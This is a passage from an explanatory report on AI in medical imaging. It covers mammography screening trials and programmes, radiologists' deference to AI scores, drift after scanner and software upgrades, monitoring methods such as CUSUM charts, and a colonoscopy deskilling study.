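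CONFIDENT-B's pathologists also went back to working without AI every two weeks. LungIMPACT had no unaided readings for comparison because the AI's findings were on screen in both arms.

A decline could show up in MASAI's control arm as a falling detection rate between 2021 and 2022. But screening found only 262 cancers in that arm, so a drop of less than about a fifth between the first and second halves of the trial would be hard to distinguish from chance.

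Radiologists could also lose skill because they read fewer examinations, even if they never defer to the AI. Twelve of MASAI's 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year. If the unit kept the same staff and used AI for every woman, someone who now reads 5,000 would read about 2,800. A unit with too few radiologists might avoid this drop by sharing the remaining work among fewer people.

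MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months. Lång and colleagues warn that good results from such trials could lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. Evidence on longer use has to come from screening programmes that use AI routinely, such as Denmark's.

The next big trial, EDITH, began recruiting in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), the researchers want to know whether AI can replace one of the two people who now read each mammogram. In Glasgow, another team is measuring whether putting suspicious chest X-rays first shortens the wait for a CT scan.

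A positive result from EDITH would let British radiologists read far fewer mammograms, but the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the tool will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. The trial could also show whether radiologists' skills change over three years, if the researchers test the same radiologists without AI at the start and end.

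## Routine use: how AI-assisted reading performs in screening programmes

American radiologists were using computer-aided detection (CAD) in routine screening two decades before MASAI. The software marked suspicious parts of a mammogram and the radiologist decided whether each mark mattered, which makes CAD a very clear example of a narrow AI tool. In everyday use, it seems to have done little good and possibly some harm.

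### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, but three years later radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised what it paid for CAD. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, estimated that CAD cost over $400 million a year.

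Early results with computer-aided detection (CAD) were discouraging. Seven of the 43 facilities in one group adopted it between 1998 and 2002. Their radiologists then recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and did about a fifth more biopsies. They found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 4.15 before. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women had cancer after the change, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

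Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with CAD and without it.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
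| Sensitivity, the 107 who did both | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the 107 who did both | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The results for the 107 doctors are the most relevant to deference because the same people worked both with and without CAD. They missed about 17% of cancers with it and 10% without it. This fits the reading experiments, in which people missed more cancers when the software had not marked them.

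Lehman and colleagues rightly urge caution about this comparison. Radiologists typically used CAD at one workplace and not at another, so the clinics and the women differed. The 107 radiologists also read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in those mammograms as in the rest of the study, they contained about 230 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 24. At the miss rate they had with CAD, the radiologists would have missed about 38. The finding therefore depends on roughly 14 cancers, and the data are consistent with anything from a large loss of sensitivity to almost none.

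CAD raised false alarms in the early study but not in the later one, perhaps because radiologists had by then learned to ignore the marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD produced 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it helped to find. A reader who has dismissed thousands of marks has little reason to take the next one seriously but might still be reassured by an image with no marks, which would leave most of the harm from deference and little of the benefit.

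Commenting on the study in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton (2015) argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice. Today's tools are more selective than CAD, which put up to four marks on an average mammogram. They also score the whole examination, so programmes can use them to decide how many people read it. As with CAD, the question is whether they work in practice, and some of the first evidence came from Denmark.

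### How Denmark's Capital Region uses AI

The screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region covers about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69. Until November 2021, two radiologists read every mammogram. The programme and its research partners first simulated several ways of using AI on 114,421 past examinations. Vejborg (2026), the head of the programme, reports in the talk *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that false positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825 when AI replaced both radiologists at a threshold that matched their sensitivity.

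The programme kept at least one radiologist for every woman. As in MASAI, Transpara's score from 1 to 10 determines how many people read an examination. One radiologist reads those with low scores, and two independently read the rest with help from the AI. Radiologists settle any disagreement, including one between a radiologist and the AI, according to University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. The AI has taken over one of the two readings for about two-thirds of women, although the researcher Andreas Lauritzen says in RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* that "AI is not taking over the radiologists' work."

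At first, a low score meant 5 or below. On 3 May 2022, less than six months after the start, the programme raised the limit to 7, so more women had a single human reader. The recall rate was 2.72% before the change and 2.29% after.

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared screening in roughly the year before AI was introduced with screening in the first 11 months of its use.

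| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found | 423 (0.70%) | 480 (0.82%) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Share of invasive cancers up to 1 cm | 36.6% | 44.9% |

Radiologists also did a third fewer readings, saving 38,977 out of 116,492.

### Fourteen cancers that the AI scored as low risk

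By the end of 2022, single readers in the Capital Region had judged 53,438 examinations with low AI scores. They recalled 215 of the women, and 14 of them had cancer. All 14 cancers were either new or in lesions that had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the two sets of images, but the AI analysed only the latest.

These radiologists exercised real control at least some of the time. They disagreed with the AI in 0.4% of cases, and about one in 15 of the women they recalled had cancer, even though the AI had put all of these women in its lowest-risk group. The radiologists could not have found these cancers if they had stopped checking. They also clearly improved on the tool by using information it lacked.

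The contribution is small, however. If the programme went on finding cancer in 0.82% of women, the 14 were only about 2% of the cancers it found in that time. Finding each one took about 3,800 readings, or about 127 hours of work at two minutes per reading, which is within the range that Vejborg gives. The figure also does not show how many cancers the single readers missed.

The radiologists' advantage may not last either, because it came from earlier images, which a developer can give to the software. The tool in the German study discussed below already used earlier images when they were available. If human judgement adds value only because the tool lacks some data, it will stop adding value once the tool gets that data.

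### Did AI cause the Danish improvement?

A before-and-after comparison credits AI with everything else that changed at the same time, and in Denmark at least two other things did.

The recall rate was unusually high in the year before AI was introduced. It had been 2.5% between July 2018 and September 2020, then rose to 3.09%. The rate with AI was 2.46%, close to the earlier figure, so most of the apparent fall may be a return to normal.

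Women screened in the AI period had also waited longer since their last screen, a median of 993 days compared with 845 before it, which gave tumours almost five more months to grow. The gap was about 18% longer, and radiologists found about 18% more cancers per woman. If detectable cancers build up steadily with time, the longer gap could explain the whole rise.

Vejborg's breakdown by length of gap is some evidence against that explanation.

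| Years since last screen | Cancers found, before AI | Cancers found, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00–2.33 | 0.73% | 1.03% |
| 2.33–2.66 | 0.64% | 0.96% |
| 2.66–3.00 | 0.66% | 0.77% |

Detection was higher with AI in every row, although the difference is statistically significant only in the middle one. But most women in the AI period were in the bottom row, so those in the other two had come back sooner than usual. They had the highest cancer rates, even though they had had less time to develop cancer since their last screening. They may have been at higher risk, since the programme gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer. If so, the middle row may compare a high-risk group with an ordinary one. AI probably did help, but these data can't show by how much.

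Interval cancers, which appear within two years of a clear screen, are a better guide to what single readers miss. Lauritzen has since reported them for 270,974 women, very probably from the same programme, 156,151 of whom were screened with AI. Interval cancers fell from 30.3% of all cancers to 26.7% with AI (p = 0.049). Sensitivity is the remaining share, so it rose from 69.7% to 73.3%.

The share of interval cancers fell because screening found more cancers, while about as many appeared afterwards as before. Screening found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women before AI, at 69.7% sensitivity, and 7.8 per 1,000 with AI, at 73.3% sensitivity. Both sets of figures imply about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women.

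This is still fairly reassuring about human control. The programme removed one of two human readers for most women, and interval cancers did not become more common. If the remaining readers had stopped examining the images, there would probably have been some increase, unless the AI's help with other cancers made up for the ones they missed.

It is less reassuring about whether patients benefit, because some of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, as in MASAI. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that existing studies offer no direct evidence that AI in screening improves survival.

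### Germany's alerts and "normal" tags

The German PRAIM study gives a closer view of how radiologists respond to an AI tool. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms in pairs. Its authors include staff of Vara, which makes the tool.

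The tool tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% of examinations it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these images without any marks. If they cleared one, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

| What happened in the AI group | Examinations |
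|---|---|
| The score crossed the alert threshold | 3,959 |
| A radiologist cleared the examination and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| The woman had cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, so they neither approved them all nor ignored them. Each accepted alert sent the case to a meeting of radiologists, who decided against recalling about half of these women. There was one cancer for every 11 alerts, a far higher yield than CAD, which produced thousands of false marks. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be a slight overstatement, since the other reader could have flagged some of them independently.

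With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. More than half of the extra cancers were *in situ*. The detection rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment; the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose, one examination at a time, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations that the AI had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because, for much of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images together, and colleagues using different viewers could not easily see each other's annotations. Because of this switching, the group without AI had more of the suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely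 to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

The correction may not be complete. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group crossed the alert threshold, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This difference would tend to raise detection in the AI group, but it might disappear in comparisons within the same pairs of radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a check in which AI should have had no effect. They found a difference of only 0.8%, but the confidence interval was wide, from −9.9% to 11.6%.

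The normal tags allow a rough test for deference. In the control group, neither radiologist used the AI viewer, although some radiologists may have noticed the tag in the worklist.

| Examinations tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

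Radiologists in the AI group found cancers in these examinations at little more than half the control group's rate, which is consistent with the tag making them look less carefully. They also spent a median of only 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on examinations with neither a tag nor an alert.

There are good reasons to interpret this cautiously. A reader who trusts the tag should recall fewer women, but recalls were slightly more common in the AI group. The counts are so small that the difference is close to what chance could produce, and they aren't adjusted for who read the images. Normal mammograms are also quicker to read with or without a tag, and nobody could time the readings in the control group.

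If the difference is real, though, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers at the control group's rate, instead of 20. The tags would have led them to miss about 16 cancers, compared with the 204 they found after alerts. Patients as a group would still be better off, even though the radiologists had become worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

### A single reader in the United States

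The Danish and German programmes started with two readers, so if one became careless, the other could catch what they missed. American radiologists normally read alone. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* describes research that Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins Medicine and colleagues published in March 2026. It was another before-and-after comparison, of 21,630 women screened without AI in 2022 and 2023 and 24,520 screened with Transpara in 2024 and 2025. All had three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis).

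The recall rate rose from 12.3% to 12.8% and detection from 6.7 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women, but neither difference was statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds, because with about 145 cancers in the first period and 171 in the second, the data are consistent with anything from a 17% fall in detection to a 30% rise. That range includes the improvements reported in Denmark and Germany. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection Without Increasing Recall* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective study of more than 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations in which detection was higher with AI.

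Ambinder and colleagues' data are more useful for judging whether radiologists reading alone keep their independence. The AI missed 15 of the 171 cancers, either by scoring the examination as low risk or by failing to mark the right place, and the radiologists found them. They also recalled 8.5% of the women whom the AI scored as low risk, so they were not trusting it blindly.

The three programmes differ enormously in how often radiologists overrule a reassuring result.

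| | Examinations the AI rated low risk or normal | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 53,438 | 215 (0.4%) | 14 | 15 |
| Germany, AI group | 154,891 | 1,905 (1.2%) | 20 | 95 |
| United States | about 15,000 | about 1,280 (8.5%) | 8 | 160 |

The American radiologists recalled low-risk women about 20 times as often as the Danish ones and found about twice as many cancers per examination. Part of the difference comes from the type of mammogram, the tool and local habits, since American radiologists already recalled many more women before AI. But the Danish readers overruled the AI least often and were right most often when they did, so frequent overruling is not a sign of good oversight.

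### What logs of agreement and overruling could reveal

A programme could learn much more about human control if it kept the radiologist's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision and the woman's later health in one record. PRAIM came close to this, and its 1,156 rejected alerts may be the best test available. About 19% of the alerts that radiologists accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. If cancer later turns up in only 1% or 2% of the women whose alerts they rejected, the radiologists could tell good alerts from bad, but not if the rate is close to 19%. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

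In Denmark, women with scores above 5 and up to 7 had two readers until 2 May 2022 and one from 3 May, which created a natural experiment. Comparing their recalls and interval cancers just before and just after the change would come close to isolating the combined effect of removing a reader and labelling the examination low risk. The overall fall in recall doesn't isolate this effect because it covers women with every score.

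Programmes could also use logs to detect slow changes. Eisemann and colleagues point out that their radiologists were still learning to use the tool and might behave differently as they get used to it. If radiologists gradually overruled the tool less often, the cause could be either learning or complacency, as it could among the radiologists who checked scans for blood clots. To find out which, a programme would have to review the mammograms of low-scoring women who later developed interval cancers and check whether more of those cancers had been visible at the time.

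## Drift: how a tool's performance changes after deployment

Readers slowly learn how far they can trust a tool, but what they have learned can go out of date if its performance drifts. Performance can drift because of new equipment or image processing, different patients, a change in medical practice or in how common the disease is, or a new version of the AI. Unless the supplier has updated the AI, it is the same program the hospital tested, so readers have no obvious reason to suspect a change.

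### An upgrade that tripled the recall rate

Researchers in Aberdeen ran a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 NHS screening examinations from 2016 to 2019 and published the results in 2023. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. At the threshold its supplier had chosen, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service actually recalled.

The supplier had trained Mia on images from several makes of mammography machine, but nobody had evaluated it on the model that Aberdeen used. The researchers therefore gave the supplier 16,204 local examinations to set a better threshold. With the first new threshold, Mia's recall rate jumped on a different date for each of four machines, and each date matched an upgrade to that machine's own software. Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards,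 while the human readers' results hardly changed.

The supplier then set the threshold at 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. The table shows the results on the 45,444 examinations not used in the calibration.

| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplier's threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, local thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
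| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

Local calibration avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers, or one for roughly every 760 recalls avoided. Even after calibration, Mia's recall rate was well above the 9% the UK accepts for double reading.

The 48% recall rate came from applying the supplier's original threshold to images from both before and after the upgrade, and no clinic acted on Mia's output. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, wrongly describes this as a live deployment in which the upgrade raised recalls to nearly 50%.

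Drift that causes extra recalls is easy to notice because someone has to deal with them. Drift that causes too few flags would be much harder to notice, because a missing flag looks the same as a normal result. One of Aberdeen's machines, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study. If the service had applied the higher threshold to that machine too, Mia would probably have flagged too few women.

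Differences like these are common. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) collected the settings of 498 mammography machines across the UK and found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. The audit did not test whether the differences affected any AI's scores. Mackenzie and colleagues write that the image change behind Aberdeen's jump was hardly visible, so a radiologist could not have predicted the jump by looking at the images. They also warn that hospitals sometimes can't reverse an upgrade.

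The effect of an upgrade also depends on the tool. *The impact of updated imaging software* compared models that use ultrasound measurements of tissue stiffness to identify breast cancer. It reports each model's AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen harmless lump. With the updated software, AUROC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third. A hospital with several tools therefore has to check each of them after an upgrade.

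Pathology tools should be vulnerable in the same way, since the image depends on the stain and the slide scanner as well as the tissue. A laboratory that changes either one changes the colours the AI analyses. Few studies seem to have followed pathology tools in daily use, so it's hard to say how often this causes problems.

### Different patients and different disease

A tool's overall accuracy can fall even if it is no worse for any individual patient. Suppose it finds 90% of cancers in fatty breasts and 70% in dense ones, which are harder to read. If 30% of the women with cancer have dense breasts, the tool finds 84% of all cancers. If that share rises to 60%, it finds 78%.

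In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of drift with real mammograms. They fed a model batches with the usual mix of patients, then halfway through began adding or removing women from one group, such as an age band. A monitoring chart quickly detected the resulting falls in performance, although a simulated shift is more clear-cut than a real one.

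Patients can also fall outside the group a tool was built for. The Royal College describes a hypothetical hospital where an AI moves urgent head scans up the queue, but only for adults. A radiographer notices something abnormal on a child's scan but defers to the AI, saying nothing because they assume it will prioritise the scan. The tool doesn't check children's scans, and the report comes several hours late.

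When a disease becomes rarer, a smaller share of the people a tool flags have it. For example, a tool might flag 90% of cancers and wrongly flag 10% of healthy women. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, about one flagged woman in 15 has it. If only 4 in 1,000 have cancer, the share falls to about one in 29. A reader used to the old rate will trust a flag too much. Changes in practice can also shift the cancer rate among the women screened, as the longer gap between screens in Denmark may have done.

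Direct measurements of this kind of drift are harder to find. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 over 19 weeks of use, but the changing epidemic is only one possible reason for the variation. Doctors may also revise the criteria for a diagnosis, and a tool trained on the old criteria then starts giving answers that are wrong under the new ones.

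### New versions of the AI

Suppliers' updates often improve their tools. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a program that its developer updated twice during live monitoring and that was more accurate in tests after each update. British researchers compared two versions of Lunit's mammography program on 600 cases from PERFORMS, the scheme that NHS readers use to test themselves. The AUROC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance.

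An average can hide considerable change, though. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored 117,709 Norwegian examinations with two versions of Transpara, the program used in the MASAI trial. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without AI.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
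| Cancers that radiologists found (737): top score of 10 | 642 | 689 |
| Cancers that radiologists found (737): low score of 1–7 | 32 | 10 |
| Interval cancers (200): top score of 10 | 90 | 89 |
| Interval cancers (200): low score of 1–7 | 61 | 67 |
| Healthy women whom radiologists recalled (3,071): top score of 10 | 774 | 963 |

The new version is clearly better at finding the cancers that radiologists find anyway, but no better at finding those that appeared after a clear screening result. It also gives its top score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled by mistake. So it agrees with radiologists more, including when they are wrong. The update could therefore improve the radiologist and tool together less than it improves the tool alone, because a second opinion helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first.

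The interval cancers also show that an update can change many individual scores while barely changing the number of cancers with a top score. After the update, 23 cancers had moved up to a 10 and 24 had moved down from it, a net fall of only one.

Some updates fix one fault and introduce another. In *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates*, Carey reports a comparison of two versions of a tool that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. On 110 scans, the new version recognised stents in 8 of the 10 patients who had them, while the old one recognised none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score dropped from 452.7 to 288.5, which could make some people's risk of heart disease look lower than it is. Radiologists preferred the old version in 58.2% of cases. In an example from the Royal College, two versions of a lung nodule tool gave different nodule counts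 on 80% of scans. For about 20% of patients, the measured size changed enough to alter their follow-up.

Updates like these can also invalidate what readers have learned about when to overrule a tool. After the update, a radiologist who had learned that the calcium tool never recognised stents would be guarding against the wrong fault. Programmes can also change what a score means without updating the software, as Denmark did when it raised its limit for single reading.

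### How a cumulative sum chart detects drift

Weekly figures vary by chance. A hospital that investigates every high week will waste a lot of time, and one that waits for an extreme week may miss a small but lasting change. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) deals with this by adding up the deviations from one week to the next:

S = max(0, previous S + observed value − baseline − allowance)

The allowance is the excess that the hospital ignores each week. The alarm sounds when S goes above a set limit. Suppose a tool normally recalls 5% of women, the allowance is 1 percentage point and the limit is 4.

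| Week | Recall rate | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 + 5 − 5 − 1 = −1, so S stays at 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% | 0 + 8 − 5 − 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 9% | 2 + 9 − 5 − 1 | 5: alarm |

A steady rate of 7% might not look alarming in any single week, but S would grow by 1 each week and set off the alarm in week five. A steady 6% would never set it off, because the allowance offsets the excess. A smaller allowance or a lower limit catches drift sooner but produces more false alarms. Kundu and colleagues also keep a second sum for falls in the rate, which a hospital needs to detect when a tool starts flagging too few people.

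*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested such a chart on mammography data. When the rate at which the AI called examinations negative shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the shift in about 5 days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. The chart can be used without knowing which women have cancer. It would have detected Aberdeen's upgrade very quickly.

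This check can miss a tool that flags the same number of people as before but the wrong ones. The Transpara update raised the share of examinations with a top score only from 10.1% to 10.7%, within the allowance in the example above, yet 116 of the 937 cancers moved into or out of the top score. A hospital could chart sensitivity instead, but cancers are rare. A clinic that screens 40 women a day will see one cancer about every three days, and may wait two years to learn of those it missed.

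### How many hospitals monitor their tools

In guidance published in March 2026, the Royal College asks departments to list their AI tools, decide what to monitor, collect the data and act on problems. It divides monitoring into people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether the AI receives the right images and returns results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). It also tells departments to be especially vigilant after any change to the AI, the scanners or the image processing. For example, if the AI's findings differed from the radiologists' in 3% of collapsed-lung cases in one audit and 8% in a later one, the department might review the cases and watch the tool more closely.

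Monitoring looks fairly common in US surveys. The government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that 79% of those hospitals monitored it after deployment. But ASTP also found that fewer hospitals monitored all or most of their models, and its survey mainly covers software that predicts things like an inpatient's risk, not tools that read images.

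Monitoring appears to be weaker in radiology. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 American and European radiologists with an interest in AI. Ten were not monitoring any AI tools, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. The interviews and the survey are now a few years old, and practice may have improved.

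Even basic monitoring is useful. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging tools of its own. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly counts showed two of them had stopped running. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the AI.

### When the reader is the yardstick

To measure a tool's accuracy, a hospital needs correct answers to compare its output with, and the radiologist's report is the easiest source. Chow and colleagues found that comparing against the report was the most common method. The Royal College prefers tissue results or the patient's eventual outcome, but accepts the report as a substitute. In its example of a detailed audit, a case counts as correct if the AI and the report agree, and experts review only the disagreements.

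When an audit checks an AI tool against radiologists' reports, the radiologist may have seen the tool's output before writing the report. If the tool starts missing cancers and the radiologist defers to it, the report will miss them too, and the audit will count those cases as correct.

Suppose 100 women have cancer and drift lowers the tool's true sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The audit counts only the cancers that appear in the radiologist's reports.

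| Reader | Finds, of cancers the tool flags | Finds, of cancers the tool misses | Tool's measured sensitivity before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Defers somewhat | 90% | 40% | 95% | 84% |
| Defers heavily | 90% | 10% | 99% | 95% |

With an independent reader, the audit correctly measures the tool's 20-point fall in performance. With a reader who defers heavily to the tool, it records a fall of only about 3 points. If the reader moves from deferring somewhat to deferring heavily while the tool gets worse, the measured figure stays at about 95% throughout. Using the same method each time is therefore not enough to detect change if the readers themselves are changing, although the Royal College suggests that an audit meant only to detect change can skip the full expert review if its method stays the same.

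This argument is an inference. The reading experiments show that people miss more cancers when a tool misses them, but no study seems to have followed a drifting tool together with readers who defer to it. The closest real example is the American study of blood clots in the lungs, where radiologists rejected far fewer of the tool's flags in the second year than in the first. An audit based on their reports would have shown the share of correct flags rising from 70% to 88%, even if the tool had not changed. The later figure might still be more accurate, if the early rejections were mistakes.

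Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show that an AI's apparent value can depend on the labels used to judge it. They asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI they had trained on labels from a public collection. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against that collection's labels. An independent panel then graded the images. Measured against the panel's grades on the 27 images it considered clear-cut, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. This is weak evidence about hospitals, because the students were not doctors and the panel members often disagreed with each other.

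The problem may not be universal, because where readers disagree with a tool as often as they did in the LungIMPACT trial, their reports would probably show a serious decline in its performance.

Asking readers to rate the tool has the same flaw as using their reports, along with some others. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital where readers could rate each output. Over 13 weeks they rated 14.9% of outputs, and 78.1% of the ratings were positive. Approval rose during that time, which could mean the tool was performing better or readers had come to trust it more. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that people tend to click on errors and not on normal results.

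### Yardsticks that escape deference

| Yardstick | Does deference distort it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue results | Not for patients who have a biopsy | Patients whom the reader and the tool both cleared don't have one |
| Interval cancers | No | They take up to two years or more to appear |
| Stored cases with known outcomes | No | The images may come from older machines |
| Chart of the tool's own flag rate | No | It does not measure accuracy |
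| Radiologists reading without the AI's output | No | It takes staff time, and radiologists also make mistakes |

Tissue results can correct only one of the two kinds of error that a reader might accept from the tool. After a false alarm, further tests will usually show that the woman is healthy, but nobody does further tests after a false all-clear.

Stored cases such as the PERFORMS sets are a good way to check a new version of the AI, because a hospital can run them before using the update on patients. They would not have revealed the drift at Aberdeen, because the AI had not changed and would have given the old images the same scores as before. To detect that kind of drift, a hospital needs new images from the upgraded machine.

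Another approach is to compare a tool with other software. Chow and colleagues mention a proposal to check each tool against two similar models. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) recommends a method that warns doctors during their work when confidence in an AI's output is low. Neither method depends on the radiologist's report, but similar models may make similar mistakes.

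Reading without the AI is the most direct check. The Royal College suggests an initial period in "shadow mode", in which the AI runs but clinicians can't see its results. This gives a clean baseline, but the period ends when the tool goes live. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that an AI has called normal. These would need to be mixed with other X-rays so that radiologists can't tell which ones the AI has called normal.

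In breast screening, such a sample would have to be very large. Danish radiologists found one cancer in about 3,800 low-scoring examinations, so they would probably find none in a sample of 1,000. The method works better for more common conditions, and it requires radiologists who can still read images well without the tool.

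## Studies of skill: what doctors and trainees can do without the AI

Researchers can test whether regular use of an AI tool weakens doctors' own skill by measuring how well they perform after the tool is removed or on days when it is off. The best-known such study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor pulls a camera back through the bowel while looking for polyps (growths on the bowel wall). The AI tool draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp.

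Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer.

### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked back at colonoscopies done by 19 doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the date determined whether the tool was on, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the tool was introduced. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre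 after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

The doctors were veterans. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was almost 28 years.

| | Before AI arrived | After, tool off | After, tool on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

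Without the tool, doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The fall seems to have been in the less dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 afterwards, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that doctors began to miss the most dangerous growths.

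### Why 19 doctors count for more than 1,443 colonoscopies

If the colonoscopies were all independent of each other, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the 6-point fall gives a range from 1.6 to 10.5 points, which is the interval that Budzyń and colleagues report.

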